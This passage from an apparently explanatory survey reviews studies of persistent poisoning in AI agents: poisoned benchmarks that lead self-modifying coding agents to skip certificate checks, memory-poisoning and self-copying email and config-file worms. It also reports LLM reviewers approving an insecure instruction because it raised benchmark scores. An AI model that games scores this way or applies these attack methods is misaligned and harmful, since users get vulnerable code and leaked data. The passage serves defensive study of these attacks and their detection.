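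| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Seven of the 11 poisoned runs made every solution vulnerable, and the other four had no effect on the solutions. With at most two runs for each combination, the study shows that the attack can work but provides little evidence of how often it would.

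The failures had different causes. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that produced unsafe code but never used the tool. Sonnet 4.5 built tools for the Darwin Gödel Machine that were safe by default, but adopted the unsafe practice in both other systems. The software around a model therefore seems to matter as much as the model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after Roesner and Kohno changed one of its prompts. The original prompt tells the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary tests with that prompt, the system never proposed the kind of tool the attack needs, so they rewrote the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable code. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not make this change. The first row of the table therefore describes a modified version of the system, and the original may well be resistant.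 SICA and Hyperagents were vulnerable without such a change.

The unsafe practice also spread to tasks unlike the benchmark. In five tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as finding a city's coordinates, the contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent and the wording. The original agents never skipped it. Ordinary testing would not reveal this, because a program that skips the check still fetches the right page unless someone is intercepting the connection.

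A backdoor closer to Thompson's login backdoor was much harder to plant. Roesner and Kohno made benchmarks containing a hidden feature that returned every stored record when a request included a certain keyword. The feature carried over to ordinary tasks in only one of nine runs, appearing there in 12 of 30 solutions. The agents tended to treat it as a peculiarity of the tasks they were working on. Skipping a certificate check, by contrast, is a common shortcut that the models already knew. Two other benchmarks built around familiar unsafe shortcuts partly succeeded in all three systems.

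### Cleaning a contaminated agent

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were vulnerable afterwards.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
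| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed against this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because an agent could pass it with or without checking certificates, so nothing favoured versions that checked them.

The failure of the security benchmark is more surprising. Its added task did not mention HTTPS, and without that cue the agent often wrote safe code. The agent passed about half the time with its unsafe instruction unchanged, and that instruction still took effect on tasks that did mention HTTPS. Nobody had designed the cue as a trigger, but it kept the test from detecting the fault much as a designed trigger would.

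Only the benchmark designed to target the fault made a large difference, and writing such a benchmark requires knowing what the fault is. Even with that benchmark, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine gained a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. SICA rewrote its instruction so that agents would skip the check only for tasks that explicitly involved unrecognised certificates. Hyperagents deleted the instruction.

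Withdrawing the poisoned benchmark therefore does not clean the agent, just as restoring the clean source code did not clean Thompson's compiler, though for a different reason. Thompson's compiler re-inserted the backdoor, whereas a self-modifying agent starts each new version from an existing one, so a bad instruction stays until some change removes it. If an engineer deleted the instruction by hand and then used only clean benchmarks, it would probably not come back, since none of the eight clean runs produced it, but Roesner and Kohno did not test this. Restoring a version from before the poisoned benchmark should also work.

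### Seen and approved

Anyone who opened a contaminated agent could have read what was wrong with it. The fault was in a tool's code in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, and in the instructions given to the coding agent in SICA and Hyperagents. Roesner and Kohno expect that ordinary code-analysis software would easily catch the fault.

In SICA, three language-model judges with different prompts review every proposed change, but they let the unsafe instruction through. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making it "universal and unconditional" because it improved the benchmark score. Their objections were about complexity and testing.

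In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers only asked for simpler guidance, and the instruction survived unchanged. Better detection would not have helped, because the reviewers had already read the instruction and been told what was wrong with it.

The researchers then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first unsafe proposal, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments. Half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were then vulnerable. In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and after that all the solutions were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a binding veto that ignores benchmark scores.

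All three systems are research prototypes, and the researchers knew of no production code written with them. The poisoned benchmarks also contained only poisoned tasks, so it remains unknown whether a few such tasks hidden in a large, otherwise clean benchmark would have the same effect.

### Poison in an agent's memory

Like a knowledge base, an agent's memory stores text and supplies some of it to the model later. The main difference is that the agent's own activity adds to the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its input.

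To measure such effects, the researchers built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, each with 3 to 60 sessions. The memory system supplied stored text before each session and saved a record afterwards. The poison appeared only once, in the result of a tool call, so it could affect later sessions only through memory.

The results below are for sequences within a single area of work, run on GPT-5.6 Luna with payloads that the researchers had refined for each memory system.

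| Memory system | Later sessions in which poison reached the model | Later sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Share of the sessions with poison in which the model received a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% | 52% |

Without the refinement, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later sessions.

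The last column is the closest here to Thompson's second trigger. A later copy is a memory entry that the system wrote or changed after the session in which the poison arrived. For example, if the agent follows a poisoned instruction, the record of what it did can put the instruction into memory again. Yang and colleagues left the supplied memories out of each new record, so these copies did not come from saving the same text twice.

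Copies make the poison harder to remove. An operator who deleted only the original entries would have left at least one copy in the model's input in 37% to 63% of the affected sessions. Searching for the attacker's exact words might miss these copies, because a memory system can paraphrase an instruction or keep only part of it. The study counted paraphrases and fragments as poison and used a language model to identify them, so the percentages depend partly on that model's classifications.

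The effect was much weaker in a fuller memory. In another test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and then mixed tasks from all four areas. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But a low rate can still add up across sessions, and with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

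Poisoned text in a memory store does not always reach the model. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the poisoned text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the poison out. An audit of the memory's contents would have found the poison, but a log of the model's input for that search would not have shown it.

### What a log of search results misses

A retrieval log is useful only if it records everything the model received. Two examples from *MemoryDojo* show how a log of search results can omit some of it.

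In a run with Letta, the agent saved the poison from session 1 in a block of core memory. Letta gives these blocks to the model every time, whatever the search returns. Before session 20, the poisoned block was still at the top of the list of memories given to the agent. A list of search results would not show this, because Letta supplied the block without searching for it.

In a run with Memora, the search returned 12 facts but not the poisoned record. Memora also adds the full records of past sessions linked to the facts it finds. One harmless fact was linked to the poisoned record, so Memora included that record in the model's input. An investigator with a log of only the 12 search results would have had no reason to suspect the memory.

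RAGForensics has the same weakness, because it repeats the search and would not examine text that reaches the model in some other way.

A log of the full model input would have contained the poisoned text in both runs. It would also help with contaminated coding agents. When SICA's agent worked on an HTTPS task, for example, the unsafe instruction was visible in the prompt. So the basic argument for tracing still holds.

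But the full input shows what the model read, not necessarily where it came from. Suppose a memory system has turned the false email about invoices into a note that the user prefers a certain forwarding address. An investigator who found this note would probably take it for a real preference unless they asked the user or traced the note back to the email.

Tracing the poison back to its source requires a record of which session wrote or changed each memory entry. *MemoryDojo* includes a tool that keeps this record, and in the Letta example the tool links the block supplied before session 20 to session 1. If the poison has been copied, an investigator may have to follow several of these links.

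### Morris II: text that copies itself between email assistants

Poisoned text can also copy itself into other people's knowledge bases. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* with an attack called Morris II. It targets assistants that automatically store incoming emails and retrieve some of them when drafting new ones.

The attacker sends one email containing a self-copying text. When the assistant later retrieves that email, the model repeats the text in its draft and adds private information from other emails. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can start again.

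Let *w* be the self-copying text and *G* the model. If an input to *G* contains *w*, the output contains both *w* and the payload. Thompson's compiler reproduced its triggers in much the same way, except that the copying mechanism was in the compiler, and here it is in the document. *G* is the model its supplier released, and *w* might still work if someone replaced *G* with another untampered model.

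Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on an assistant they had built, using 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. With 20 emails retrieved for each draft, the whole process succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft. That figure probably overstates the attack's effectiveness. Each employee's store held only 101 emails, including the poisoned one, so an email picked at random would also have been among the 20 retrieved about a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 50,000 emails, the poisoned one would compete with far more emails for those 20 places.

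They also tested whether the text survives repeated copying, assuming each assistant retrieves it. More than 90% of copies still worked until the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the input. The rate also varied by model, from 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

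*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work as showing that such a worm is feasible, and notes that nobody observed it spreading on public email systems. The attack is also easy to spot, because a user who reads the draft before sending it would see private information they had not asked to include and, normally, the self-copying text.

### Catching the copy

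Defenders can look for the copying. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each draft with the emails the model received. An ordinary draft may reuse a few phrases, but a draft carrying the worm repeats a long passage almost exactly. The detector caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts, which is tolerable if a flag only leads a user to reread the draft.

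The detector also did well with different payloads and unfamiliar versions of the self-copying text. On a different collection of emails, its AUC varied more, from 0.79 to 0.97. The researchers did not test it against attackers trying to evade it.

Cohen and colleagues later renamed the attack RAGworm. In the version presented at a security conference in 2025, they report that each compromised assistant could compromise 20 more within one to three days, depending on how many emails people send. The updated detector again caught every worm, falsely flagged 1.7% of drafts, and added at most 38 milliseconds of delay.

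A content audit could find this text too, since every infected store contains a readable copy. But an audit covers only one store at one moment, so after an operator deletes the text from one mailbox, another infected assistant can send it back.

### Worms in files that agents always load

Morris II can act only when a search retrieves it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that use text as malware, distinguishes this kind of persistence from the kind that does not depend on retrieval. The second kind is possible when an agent loads certain files every time it starts, much as Letta always supplies its core memory to the model.

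*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal AI agents. The worm's text gets an agent to save it in a configuration file, which becomes part of the agent's instructions at every start, and the agent then passes the text on to other agents. The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% across five models. In a separate test, the text was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 runs.

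The file is plain text, so its owner could have opened it and read the worm at any time. When a model had to rewrite the text for the next agent, the wording gradually became vaguer and less authoritative, which limited how far the worm spread. Thompson's compiler didn't have this problem, because a working compiler copies its stored text exactly.

Zhang and colleagues found that running agents in an isolated environment, an option OpenClaw already has, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary protections turned on. Simple warnings may also help against some kinds of self-spreading text. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt. These survived in shared files after the agents' working context was cleared, but did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them.

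Cleaning agents individually may not be enough to remove a worm once it has spread. Zhang and colleagues modelled a network of 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others, in which operators cleaned half the infected agents in every round of contact. Between 37% and 58% of the agents remained infected because their neighbours kept passing the worm back to them. The researchers assumed that all agents were equally exposed and that a cleaned agent was as easy to infect as before. The second assumption would not hold if operators isolated each agent after cleaning it.
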